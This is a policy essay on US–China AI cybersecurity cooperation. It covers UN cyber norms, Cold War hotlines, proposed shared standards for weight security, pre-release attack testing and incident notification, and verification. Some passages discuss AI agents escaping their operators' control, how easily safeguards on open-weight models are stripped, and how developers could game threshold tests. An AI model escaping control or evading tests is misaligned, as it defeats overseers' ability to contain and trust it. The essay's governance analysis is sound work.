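In July 2015, the UN Group of Governmental Experts (2015), with experts from 20 governments including the United States, China and Russia, published eleven "voluntary, non-binding" norms for states' behaviour online. Under the norms, states should not damage critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals, or knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts. They should also encourage responsible reporting of software vulnerabilities and not attack one another's computer emergency teams. That December, the General Assembly called on all members to follow the norms.

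The infrastructure norm, as reproduced in ICT4Peace's *Recommendations contained in paragraph 13 of the 2015 report* (2021), covers only activity that is contrary to a state's "obligations under international law" and that "intentionally damages" infrastructure or impairs its use. Officials often describe it as a peacetime rule, partly because the law of war permits some attacks on infrastructure that serves a military purpose.

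In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in western Ukraine for several hours. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack, which Russia denies carrying out. Russia had helped write the norms that year, but it was already involved in fighting in eastern Ukraine, so even this case is not a clear test of a peacetime rule.

Intruders who break in and wait are a harder problem, because a state that has not yet damaged anything can argue that it has kept to the norm. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center reported that Russian government hackers had entered the operational networks of US energy companies in 2017, possibly to prepare for later disruption. In February 2024 US agencies said that a Chinese state group known as Volt Typhoon had hidden in the networks of American energy, water, transport and communications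 organisations, in some cases for at least five years, so that it could disrupt them in a crisis. China denies this. The New York Times reported in 2019 that the United States had placed code in Russia's power grid, which Trump denied.

The norm on reporting vulnerabilities sets no deadline and does not forbid governments from using what they learn. The US and China can therefore both claim to follow it, although the US keeps some vulnerabilities secret and China requires companies to report vulnerabilities to a ministry.

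The UN has set up a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, which held its first full session in July 2026. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), Pakistan asked for clear commitments to keep health care, energy and water off limits in peace and war. The Red Cross said cyber operations in recent conflicts had cut off power, banking and water, and had also affected medical facilities. Russia pressed for legally binding agreements, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026).

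A binding agreement alone would not show who carried out an attack or whether dormant code was meant to spy or to destroy. interface's *From launch to delivery* argues that the forum's success depends more on states carrying out existing commitments than on adding new ones. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* warns that permanence "resolves less than it promises". The norms give governments agreed words for condemning an attack, and the UN process has produced a worldwide directory of officials to contact. It is unknown whether the norms have prevented any attacks, since attacks that states decide against leave no public record.

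### Contact between Washington and Moscow

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between the American and Soviet leaders took hours to send, decode and translate. The following June, the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, which operators tested every hour. It carried text rather than speech, so each side could write in its own language and think before replying.

In June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. Israel said the attack was a mistake. The US Navy sent aircraft towards the ship, and Soviet commanders could have thought America was joining the war. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why the aircraft were flying. An AI incident channel would carry similar messages.

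American and Soviet warships often followed each other closely and aimed weapons at each other, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships twice in two days. Under the Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972, neither navy had to give up ships or patrols, but each promised to stay clear of the other's formations, signal its intentions and not simulate attacks on the other's ships. Officers exchanged information about incidents through naval attachés and met every year to review them.

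Serious incidents became much rarer, although in 1988 Soviet vessels deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. As with the 2015 agreement, something else may also have contributed, in this case the general improvement in relations in 1972. But the naval agreement survived when relations worsened, and the yearly meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979.

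### Calls that Beijing did not take

The American and Chinese presidents have had a direct line since 1998, and the two countries' defence ministries have had one since 2008. In April 2001, after a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near the island of Hainan, the US ambassador spent hours trying to reach a Chinese official who would talk. The leaders' 2015 meeting produced new military arrangements for crisis communications. Yet in 2021 Kurt Campbell, then the White House's coordinator for Asia, said that on the few occasions Americans had used the hotline, it rang for hours in an empty room. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined a call from the American defence secretary, saying that Washington had not created the right atmosphere.

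One likely reason China refuses hotline calls is that its officers rarely have the authority to discuss a crisis before the party's leaders have settled on a position. Another is that Beijing may think a dependable hotline would make it safer for American forces to operate near China. Refusing a call is also a way to show anger.

Hotlines between the two countries have worked when China wanted what the caller was offering. In October 2020 General Mark Milley, America's most senior military officer, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, because intelligence suggested that Beijing feared an American attack. Li took the call, and Milley assured him that no attack was coming.

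### What the lasting agreements had in common

| Arrangement | What it limited | Could the other side see a breach? | Who had to respond | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet hotline, 1963 | Nothing | An unanswered message would be obvious | National leaders, through operators always on duty | Leaders used it in crises |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Dangerous manoeuvres | Usually, and at once | Naval officers | Fewer serious incidents |
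| US–China theft promise, 2015 | Hacking for commercial gain | Sometimes the theft, rarely its purpose | Ministers, twice a year | Fewer known intrusions, then US accusations of a breach |
| UN norms, 2015 | Damage to infrastructure and other harmful acts | Often the damage, rarely hidden access | No standing body to judge breaches | States still accuse one another of attacks |
| US–China military lines, from 2008 | Nothing | An unanswered call is obvious | Officials who may lack authority to speak | Some calls unanswered |

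Shared interest seems to matter most. In 2014 and 2015 the US and Chinese militaries adopted rules for encounters at sea and in the air that resembled the 1972 agreement, and breaches were just as easy to see. But the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. The Soviet navy sailed the same oceans as the American navy and also wanted its ships left alone, whereas China would rather American patrols stayed away from its coast, so it can gain by making them feel dangerous.

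R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* cites two worse failures: the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships until Japan withdrew, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union secretly broke on a huge scale. R Street blames both failures partly on poor verification and concludes that Washington should talk to Beijing about AI but sign nothing binding. The biological case supports this argument well, but the naval case supports it less clearly, because battleships are hard to hide and Japan announced its withdrawal. Both treaties limited what weapons a country could have, while the Incidents at Sea agreement limited only how crews behaved when they met, so neither navy gave up much by keeping it.

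The naval agreement's narrow scope helped because a crew could tell when another ship had broken the rules. The 2015 promise on theft was also narrow, but whether a theft broke it depended on the motive, which outsiders couldn't see.

The two countries have some shared interest in AI incidents. According to an assessment in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Beijing fears that American companies could build powerful cyber tools, deny China access to them and leave its networks exposed. This gives Beijing a reason to want contact in a crisis. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (2026), MacCarthy and Schonander cite American and Soviet work on arms-control monitoring as a precedent for exchanging ways to test AI models, though they accept that the comparison is incomplete.

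The naval comparison is weakest on control. A captain takes orders from a government and sails under its flag, but companies and a British testing institute were running the agents behind the accidents of 2026, and anyone can run an open-weight model. Xi's warning in 2015 that he couldn't answer for everyone in China matters much more if one person with a downloaded model can do the work of a team. Unlike two crews that nearly collide, the victim of an agent may also not know who was involved.

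An AI incident may leave less time to respond, too. GPT-6.2 Astra once got through AISI's hardest test network in just over five hours, so waiting half a day for someone to answer a call could be too long. The message may also be riskier to send. Johnson revealed little by explaining the flight of aircraft that Soviet forces could see, whereas a useful warning about an AI agent might have to identify the vulnerability it was exploiting. A government could avoid much of that risk by admitting the accident and listing the network addresses involved, but a victim who still didn't know about the vulnerability would remain exposed to further attacks.

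## What a shared standard could require

Most published proposals for the US–China talks are short essays aimed at the summits of 2026. They deal mainly with what officials should discuss, and few define duties precisely enough to identify a violation. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classifies the September agreements as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, unenforced steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. A standard would also have to specify who must do what, and by when.

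### What analysts have proposed

MacCarthy and Schonander make the least demanding proposal, an exchange of methods that would cover a short list of risks, including models that help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. They cite the 2024 statement on nuclear decisions as a precedent. They argue that each government already wanted humans in charge of those decisions, so the two sides had to negotiate only the timing and setting of the announcement.

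Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, describes a framework he calls "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). Under this framework, each country tests its models and restrains its developers for its own reasons, without waiting for the other. This protects safety work from disputes over tariffs. It does less to stop attackers from switching to whichever country's models refuse the fewest requests, because they can keep doing so until both countries act.

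Scott Singer, also at Carnegie, would start with testing. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), Singer compares AI testing to crash-testing cars, but notes that AI tests are immature and that models change after release. The two sides could compare how they organise red teams, the people who try to make a model misbehave. They should not share the prompts they use to extract sensitive data from models, or specialist knowledge in fields such as biology.

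Triolo's red lines would also cover biosecurity, autonomous military escalation and use by third parties, and a crisis mechanism would support them. McGuire is the only one of these writers who wants both countries to give up some capability. Washington would be hard to persuade, since *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Persuading Beijing may be even harder. *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), argues that China is extremely unlikely to accept limits on its ability to catch up, and that Washington must first change the conditions that make Beijing unwilling.

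Chinese scholars have proposed fairly concrete measures, most of them voluntary. Xiao proposes that the two governments agree on protected categories of critical infrastructure, draw up "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities and compare their expectations for testing before release. In the Brookings collection, Zheng Lefeng wants the two countries to agree on red lines and then take them to the United Nations. Zheng draws on nuclear non-proliferation but accepts that governments can't guard AI as they guard uranium. Qi Haotian prefers small, separate steps, such as basic safeguards that each country adopts in parallel.

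Another scholar, whose argument is summarised in the newsletter AI Safety in China, insists on reciprocity, arguing that China would not accept "being folded passively into" assessment or compliance rules that Washington had defined alone. This could be an obstacle, because the best-known tests of attack ability are British and American.

People who have negotiated with China expect less from talks than people who work on AI safety do. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, reports asking seven former US officials and six people involved in unofficial dialogues to rate twelve possible topics. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk, and using new models to close vulnerabilities in open-source software. Chemical, biological and nuclear threats were among the leading topics when Kimmel combined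 feasibility with value. The panel was very small, and its thirteen members came from Kimmel's contacts and referrals. Still, neither government has much reason to oppose repairing open-source software.

### Expertise without authority

In both countries, the people who best understand the models lack authority over them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the "expertise-authority gap" and describes it as a more immediate obstacle than mistrust.

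On the American side, CAISI has the most experience testing frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI let it evaluate their models, but they do so voluntarily, and CAISI cannot stop a release. It is also exposed to political pressure. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in the job. The NSA has far more power, but Asia Society doubts that an intelligence agency belongs in the first rounds of talks with Beijing.

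In China, the Cyberspace Administration can keep a generative AI service from the public, though it mainly controls content. Shanghai AI Laboratory can test models but has no power over companies. CnAISDA, an association that represents China in some AI safety circles, is a network of such institutions and does no testing itself. The foreign ministry leads many of the talks but cannot direct the relevant ministries.

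For any duty in a shared standard, each country would need one body that can test or investigate and another that can compel compliance.

### Protecting model weights

A shared standard could require a developer whose model exceeded an agreed level of ability to attack computer systems to guard the model's weights to a stated level of security, unless the developer chose to publish them. The aim would be to keep a criminal group or a third country from running the model without safeguards.

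*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, sets out the best-known security scale, which ranks defences by how capable an attacker they would probably stop.

| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Rough resources of that attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
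| 3 | A crime syndicate or a malicious insider | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A routine operation by a leading state | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues judged that no developer could then reach level 5, and that getting there would need help from national security agencies.

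A shared standard could plausibly require only level 3, because both governments want to keep criminals away from the strongest models. At levels 4 and 5, the likely attackers include the two governments, and each would like its own companies to be at level 5 and the other's at level 2. Each country can set higher levels for its own companies, and Washington has strong reasons to do so.

A company that announces it is certified at level 3 tells foreign spies how large an operation they need. A developer should therefore prove its level only to its own government, which would tell the other government that the country's developers meet the minimum. In the United States, the Commerce Department could do this with technical help from the NSA. In China, the Ministry of Public Security already runs a network security scheme that also has five levels, but it ranks systems by the damage their failure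 would cause.

Companies from both countries have written a related standard together, which shows that agreement is possible, at least when their governments don't have to sign. Hale reports in *First international standard for LLMs to be developed by US-China tech coalition* that Ant, Baidu and Tencent worked with Google, Meta and Microsoft on security requirements for the language model supply chain. The requirements address data leaks, tampering and suppliers that break the rules.

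### Testing attack ability before release

A shared standard could require developers to run an agreed set of attack tests on each new frontier model, with its safeguards off, and give the results to a national authority some weeks before release. Today, a developer can publish a model without anyone knowing how much it would help an attacker. Advance warning would let software makers and owners prepare.

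A shared standard could build on existing work in both countries. The American order of June 2026 lets developers give the government up to 30 days' advance access. Version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, covers loss of control and includes a system for grading risks. Singer notes that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found Shanghai AI Laboratory's results on extreme risks similar to Anthropic's. In October 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell proposed that NIST set measurable safety requirements and that independent auditors check models against them, according to IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026).

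Exchanging test scores and tasks would reveal each side's abilities and fears. According to Asia Society, Chinese researchers also argue that they need access to a model to assess it properly, which officials in Washington tend to interpret as a request for American technology. A shared test that each country ran on its own models would avoid that dispute. The test would probably have to be an old cyber range that neither side minded sharing. Developers could train their models on it, so both countries would still need their own private tests.

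### Controlling access to the strongest models

The standard could also require developers to check who their customers are before letting them use a model's full attack abilities, keep records of that use, and close the accounts of people who attempt crimes. This would hinder criminals who now rent attack abilities they could not build themselves. Chan would also have the two countries share information about these people, so that someone banned by an American company could not open an account with a Chinese one.

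Banks have done similar checks for decades. The United States and China both belong to the Financial Action Task Force, which sets the international standards for identifying bank customers and reporting suspicious payments. Developers would do most of the checking under this rule too, and the US Commerce Department and the Cyberspace Administration of China could inspect their procedures.

Sharing the results would be much harder than collecting them. A list of banned accounts might include the other government's hackers, as it presumably would have in the campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. Each government would want to remove some names and would suspect the other of doing the same. An exchange limited to fraud and extortion gangs might still work, since neither government has much reason to protect gangs that attack its own banks.

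The main problem is that each country's access rules would treat the other's citizens as a risk. By July, Project Glasswing had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Anthropic had refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. MacCarthy and Schonander quote Triolo as saying that giving Chinese institutions such access is now "politically radioactive" in Washington. Beijing has little reason to endorse a rule that would keep the best defensive tools from Chinese hospitals. American companies could help those hospitals without giving them the models by telling them about flaws the models find in their software.

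### Reporting flaws that models find

A shared standard could require anyone who uses a frontier model to search other people's software for flaws to report each confirmed serious one to the software's maker within seven days, whichever country the maker is in. They must not publish the flaw before it is fixed or an agreed deadline passes. The rule would aim to prevent flaws from staying unfixed after one person's model has found them, since other people's models could then exploit them.

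International standards already cover most of this. ISO/IEC 29147 explains how to receive and publish vulnerability reports, and ISO/IEC 30111 explains how to investigate and fix the vulnerabilities. The US and Chinese standards bodies both belong to ISO. Neither standard was written for thousands of reports in a month, so a new rule should also require whoever finds a flaw to confirm that it is real and, where possible, to send a draft patch.

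Until a flaw is patched, a report describing it can be used to plan an attack, and any government that sees the report learns of an opening in the other country's networks. A Chinese company that reports a flaw in its own product to its ministry within 48 hours, as Chinese law requires, would create that problem for American users. The American review process lets agencies keep some flaws secret, which creates the same problem for Chinese users. Neither government is likely to give up these powers, so a realistic rule would apply to companies and researchers but exempt intelligence agencies, which would be a major limitation.

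Open-source software is the best place to start. American and Chinese companies run many of the same programs, and no government owns them. The two countries could jointly fund their maintainers without exchanging secrets, and each could count the resulting patches.

Xiao also proposes "AI vulnerability notification", which could include flaws in AI systems themselves. When China's vulnerability database reported an alleged backdoor in Claude, a contact point for such flaws might have let Anthropic answer before companies started banning the product.

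### Notifying incidents

A shared standard could require each government to notify the other within 12 hours of learning that an AI system in its territory is out of its operator's control and may be affecting the other country's networks. The message would give the time, the network addresses involved, what the government is doing to stop the system and the name of someone to call. The purpose is to keep the victim from mistaking an accident for an attack.

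Lucy Luo's *The U.S. and China Need an AI Hotline*, also published by Carnegie, argues that a new hotline should fix the shortcomings of earlier crisis links and meet the demands of frontier AI. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* says existing channels have gaps in speed, expertise, protocols and resilience.

These gaps suggest that, to be fast enough, the line would need staff on duty day and night who could confirm an alert and answer simple questions without waiting for political approval. Some of them would have to be able to read an agent's logs. They would also need forms agreed in advance in both languages, so that they would not have to translate terms such as "loss of control" for the first time during an emergency. The line would have to run on equipment separate from the networks that an escaped agent might have entered.

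In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), Sun Chenghao and Zhou Bo, both at Tsinghua University, make similar proposals. Sun proposes naming the responsible departments and deciding which incidents require notification, and Zhou wants clear conditions for making contact. Xiao would start more modestly, with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies. A 2024 proposal in Lawfare left open whether to build a dedicated line or use existing ones. Existing lines would be quicker to arrange, but the Chinese military tends not to answer them, which is a strong argument for a new line run by civilians.

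The thresholds would work better in two tiers. An urgent tier would cover any incident that might currently be affecting the other country's systems. A routine tier would collect smaller accidents for a confidential meeting every few months, which would make reporting them less humiliating. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing dialogue of this kind and draw on the 1998 agreement under which the two militaries discuss safety at sea. They think such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. But China cancelled the maritime talks in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two countries should explicitly agree not to cancel a channel for AI accidents in that kind of protest.

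Bessent wants each country to be able to alert the other quickly when one of its own models is involved in a serious incident, according to EconoTimes. But if a gang in a third country runs a downloaded Chinese model, Beijing may not know about the attack, and Washington may know first. The duty to alert should therefore fall on whichever government has the information, wherever the model came from. A victim should also be able to ask a question and get at least an acknowledgement.

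The best precedent is probably the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments negotiated within months of Chernobyl. The United States and China both belong to it. It requires a state to promptly tell other states that may be affected what happened, when and where. Governments have a reason to report a nuclear accident early because radiation crosses borders whether or not they admit to it, but they may have less reason to report an AI accident, which might never be traced.

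### A threshold rule, worked through

A hypothetical rule might read, "A developer may not publish the weights of a model that finishes The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs until an assessor has examined its safeguards." Even with a rule this specific, a developer, an assessor and a foreign government could each apply it honestly and reach different verdicts.

The rule does not specify a computing budget. With 100 million tokens per run, the first version of Claude Mythos Preview finished exactly 3 of 10 runs, so the rule would have applied to it. A limit of 20 million tokens would almost certainly have exempted the same model.

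Counting tokens also favours cheap models. A model that finishes 5% of its runs would have only about a 1% chance of triggering the rule. But if it were as cheap as DeepSeek V4-Pro, an attacker could make 70 attempts for the price of one run with a leading model, and would have about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. This overstates the danger, because failed attempts on a real network might alert someone, but a budget in dollars would still be fairer than one in tokens.

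Ten runs are also too few to judge reliably a model whose true finish rate is close to the 30% threshold. The table shows the chance that the rule would apply to models with different true finish rates, using that threshold with 10 runs and with 50.

| True finish rate | Rule applies with 10 runs (3 finishes) | Rule applies with 50 runs (15 finishes) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | Under 0.1% |
| 20% | 32% | 6% |
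| 30% | 62% | 55% |
| 40% | 83% | 95% |

With ten runs, a model with a true completion rate of 20% would reach the threshold about a third of the time, while one with a true rate of 40% would stay under it about one time in six. A developer could also cheat without falsifying anything, by running several sets of ten and submitting the one with the lowest completion rate. A model with a true rate of 30% has a 38% chance of staying under the threshold in one set, and a 76% chance of doing so in at least one of three. To prevent this, the rule would have to count every run or have someone other than the developer do the testing.

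The choice of range matters more than either of these. If the rule named AISI's "Doing Life" range, Kimi K3.1 Pro would trigger it with 3 finishes in 10, while Mythos 5, with 2, would not, although AISI considers the two models comparable. If it named Zero Energy, neither model would trigger it. There would be little point in naming The Last Ones now, because models as capable as Kimi K3.1 Pro are already public, and holding back another would deny attackers very little. The threshold should be above the best open-weight model and rise as these models improve.

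A better version might apply to any model that finishes at least 15 of 50 runs on any of three current ranges, at a stated cost per run. Assessors would test the model with its safeguards off and with good tools. At $85 a run, the 150 runs would cost less than $13,000. The two governments would also need to agree on who replaces a range once models have beaten it, and what an assessor does next.

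### Open-weight models

For a closed model, an assessor could check whether the safeguards stop people from using it for attacks. For an open-weight model, the only meaningful test would be to give a skilled team a fixed budget and a week or two to remove the safeguards, then run the cyber range again. Current safeguards would probably fail this test. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks, so the team wouldn't even need to remove its safeguards. The hypothetical rule, if applied honestly, would therefore amount to a ban on publishing the weights of the strongest models.

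China would see a ban on publishing model weights as an attack on its industry, and MacCarthy and Schonander warn against using US–China talks to press for one. The ban would also apply to American companies that publish weights.

Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper take nearly the opposite view. In The Wire China, they call open-weight models a promising place to begin, because researchers anywhere can download one and check it against a standard without having to trust its developer. They propose a joint technical group to work towards shared standards for high-risk open models. Regulators in both countries have begun related work. In 2025 China's Cyberspace Administration urged developers of open models to assess security flaws more thoroughly. A government-affiliated Chinese think tank has tested 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks, and in the US, CAISI tests Chinese open models.

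Publishing a model's weights makes a false test result easy to expose, but outsiders can usually check the result only after publication, when nobody can take the weights back. The standard would therefore have to rely on the developer's own government to check the result beforehand, while the release could still be stopped.

Another approach is to regulate the websites that distribute models. In *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* (Tech Policy Press), MacCarthy suggests that the United States could require hosts such as GitHub and Hugging Face to offer foreign open models only if they pass American safety certification, and that China might adopt a similar system. This would influence ordinary businesses, which download from well-known sites, but would do little to stop a determined attacker, who needs only one copy from one uncooperative host. Requiring certification only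 for foreign models would also fail the test of reciprocity.

Delaying the publication of a model's weights looks more promising than banning it. A developer whose model passed the threshold could sell it as a service for, say, six months, give defenders early access and then publish the weights. Chinese companies would keep most of the benefits of openness, and software makers would get time to patch. A developer would lose some users to rivals that published sooner, so neither country is likely to impose a delay unless it expects the other to do the same. Sheehan's parallel approach is therefore not enough here, and negotiation might be worth the difficulty.

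### Objections

Some critics fear that any cooperation would strengthen the rival. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that sharing the "seatbelts and brakes" of AI could let Chinese organisations drive "faster and more dangerously". It notes that American officials hesitated to give Pakistan electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because Pakistan might then have kept its weapons at higher readiness. Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor that talks would probably involve theft of intellectual property.

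The objection is strong against sharing techniques that make models more reliable, because reliability is useful for any purpose, including military ones. It is much weaker against an incident form or a promise to report flaws to software makers. In the 1960s American officials also deliberately let the Soviet Union learn about the same kind of nuclear lock, because Americans were safer if nobody could fire a Soviet weapon by accident. Former US officials argue that talks would also give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, as Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. China would also learn something about the United States.

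The R Street Institute would avoid formal frameworks and verifiable metrics "at all costs", since they could hold back American developers while Chinese developers continued. That is a good reason to leave limits on capability out of the first agreement. It is a weaker reason to leave out a test that American companies already run, and a much weaker reason to leave out an alert line.

Others worry about how a standard would affect defenders. When Washington cut off Fable 5 in June, legitimate users lost access too. A Chinese open model helped contain the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Access rules could easily shut out many more defenders, particularly small hospitals that can't prove they are trustworthy. Testing need not cause much delay, because many runs can go on at once, and even on AISI's hardest range, GPT-6 Astra's median run took less than two days. Approval could take far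 longer than the test, so the standard should set a deadline after which a developer may proceed if the authority has not objected.

Smaller companies could reasonably object too. Qi warns that restrictive rules could raise barriers for late-developing economies, and the same reasoning applies to start-ups. Almost any developer of a frontier model could afford $13,000 of tests, but level 4 security takes staff and buildings that only the largest companies have. If the rules covered only models above a set level of ability, most small developers would be exempt, and public laboratories could run the tests for the rest. This would not help a small company that trained a very capable model but couldn't afford to guard it. The security requirement would be a barrier for that company, and it is hard to see how to remove it without letting the weights be stolen.

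## What each side could verify

A government that took on the burdens of a shared standard would want to know whether the other government was bearing them too. Checking that another party is keeping an agreement is called verification. For AI, according to a brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board summarised in CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, outsiders would confirm how developers trained a system, what it can do and whether anyone tested its safety properly. Nobody can yet do all of this for a closed model in a rival country, but checking some duties in a cybersecurity standard would require much less.

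### Why models are hard to inspect

An inspector who finds the declared copy of a model's weights in place learns nothing about other copies, because the weights are a file and copying a file leaves the original where it was. Arms inspectors can count missiles because a missile that someone moves is no longer in its original place. A file of a trillion weights, at one byte each, is about a terabyte and fits on an ordinary portable drive.

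The file doesn't show what the model can do, either. Testers have to run the model to find out, and its score depends on the budget and tools they give it. A developer can also train the model further after the inspectors leave.

Proving that a country has no undeclared model is harder still. Inspectors can disprove the claim by finding one, but they cannot prove it by finding nothing, however many sites they search. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that robust agreements on making cyberweapons are infeasible, since states can develop and stockpile them in secret. A model that a spy agency kept for breaking into networks would raise the same problem.

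Any inspection thorough enough to settle these doubts would also give the inspector a good opportunity to spy. To judge how well a laboratory guards its weights, an inspector has to learn which employees can reach them, how the network is laid out and which alarms work, all of which would also help a thief. To judge how well a model attacks, the inspector has to use it without safeguards, and could remember any vulnerabilities the model found. The inspecting side takes a risk too, because its choice of tests reveals which attacks it fears. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the research group behind Harack and colleagues' report, says an ideal scheme would show that a rival is following the rules while keeping both sides' most important secrets safe.

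Nuclear inspectors face a milder form of the dilemma, and the host country's staff accompany them throughout. Escorts could stop someone inspecting computer systems from photographing a network diagram, but the inspector could still remember it.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task into four claims that an inspecting government has to check:

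- Developers described their declared work accurately.
- That work obeys the rule.
- Nobody used the known data centres for undeclared work.
- There are no hidden data centres.

A careful cheater will cheat in whichever way is hardest to detect. Suppose inspectors would catch a false description 90% of the time, a secret computing job in a known data centre 80% of the time and a hidden data centre 20% of the time. The cheater would hide a data centre, so the whole scheme would catch them only about 20% of the time, and improving the other two checks would barely help.

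### What American industries learned

The United States has decades of experience checking whether companies protect dangerous or sensitive things. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone et al., RAND, 2025) compares the security rules for nuclear plants, chemical sites, health records, the power grid, payment cards and government data. It finds that a security regime needs leadership with enough authority and staff, clear security requirements, verification and enforcement, and that companies complied less where one of these was weak.

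Each of the four has failed somewhere. The industry body for the power grid could not compel companies to follow its standards until Congress gave it the authority in 2005. In health care, the number of investigators fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, and at one point 60 people oversaw more than a million organisations, or about 17,000 each. Officials did not update the cybersecurity guidance for chemical sites for more than a decade. The law behind the chemical rules expired in 2023, and the government could no longer enforce them.

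Health regulators at first relied mainly on organisations' assessments of themselves. When the regulators began auditing a sample, they found widespread failures, and many organisations lacked basic safeguards. The Pentagon also let its contractors certify their own security. Audits in 2019 found contractors without multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Many contractors now need an independent assessment. Automatic checks can fail too. Some scanners that test payment-card systems missed known vulnerabilities, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates.

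Leadership and enforcement don't transfer well to rival states, because no regulator has authority over the United States and China. Each government could regulate its own developers, but the other would have to trust that regulator or check its work. Neither government could fine the other or revoke its licence. If one broke the agreement, the other could only stop complying, impose sanctions or complain publicly.

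The lesson about requirements applies better to a US–China standard. Mitch and colleagues distinguish prescriptive rules, which name a specific measure, from outcome-based rules, which set a goal and let the company choose the method. Chemical sites had 18 such goals. Outcome-based rules suit varied businesses, but an auditor has to judge whether a company has done enough, and neither government would readily accept the judgement of the other's auditor. A prescriptive rule such as "answer every alert within an hour" leaves much less room for dispute.

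Self-certification would probably work even worse between rivals than it did domestically, where companies had reason to fear an audit. Audits would be easier to carry out than they were with a million clinics, because a small team of good auditors could visit all of the perhaps few dozen developers of highly capable models. Mitch and colleagues could not establish which regimes produced the best security, because little data on companies' actual performance is public.

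### Declarations and audits

In the simplest scheme, each government declares its developers, their models above an agreed level of ability, the dates of their tests and the country's large data centres. Auditors then compare a sample of the entries with companies' records and machines. This can show that the declared items are as described, but it provides little evidence about anything a government leaves out.

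*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the UN nuclear agency's methods one by one for their use in AI. The agency's inspectors can compare an operator's accounts with the uranium present, and a shortfall is evidence that some has gone elsewhere. Inspectors could count chips in the same way, but not models, because copying a model leaves no shortfall.

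Audits are among the few methods that governments could use immediately. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to practical use. The group closest to use includes physical inspection and cloud companies' billing records, which show how many chips a customer used and for how long. The most demanding audits, which involve visiting at short notice, dismantling hardware and constantly monitoring for deception, are not yet feasible.

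How much random inspections find depends on how common cheating is. If a share p of many sites break a rule and inspectors visit k of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If 5% of sites break the rule, inspectors who visit 20 sites have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of finding at least one violation. They would need 59 visits to raise that chance to 95%.

A single hidden model is much harder to find. If it is at one of 100 sites, 20 inspections have only a 20% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance takes 95 inspections. Inspectors who visited a different 20 sites each year would be certain to visit the right one within five years if the model stayed in place. But its owner could move the file in an afternoon. If the owner moved it to a random site every year, the inspectors' chance of visiting the right site at the right time would fall to about 67% over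 five years.

These figures also assume that inspectors recognise a violation whenever they are in the right building. If they recognise only half the violations at the sites they visit, the 64% falls to about 40% and the 20% to 10%. Inspectors may also make false accusations. If an innocent site looks guilty 2% of the time, 20 inspections of innocent sites have about a one-in-three chance of producing at least one false accusation. A false accusation could do more damage than a missed violation, because the two governments already suspect each other.

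Good information improves the odds more than extra visits do. If a tip narrows the 100 sites to 25, the same 20 inspections have an 80% chance of finding the hidden model, up from 20%. Random audits are therefore a reasonable way to deter ordinary companies from cheating, but they would probably miss a single model that a state had decided to hide.

### Tests run jointly or by a neutral party

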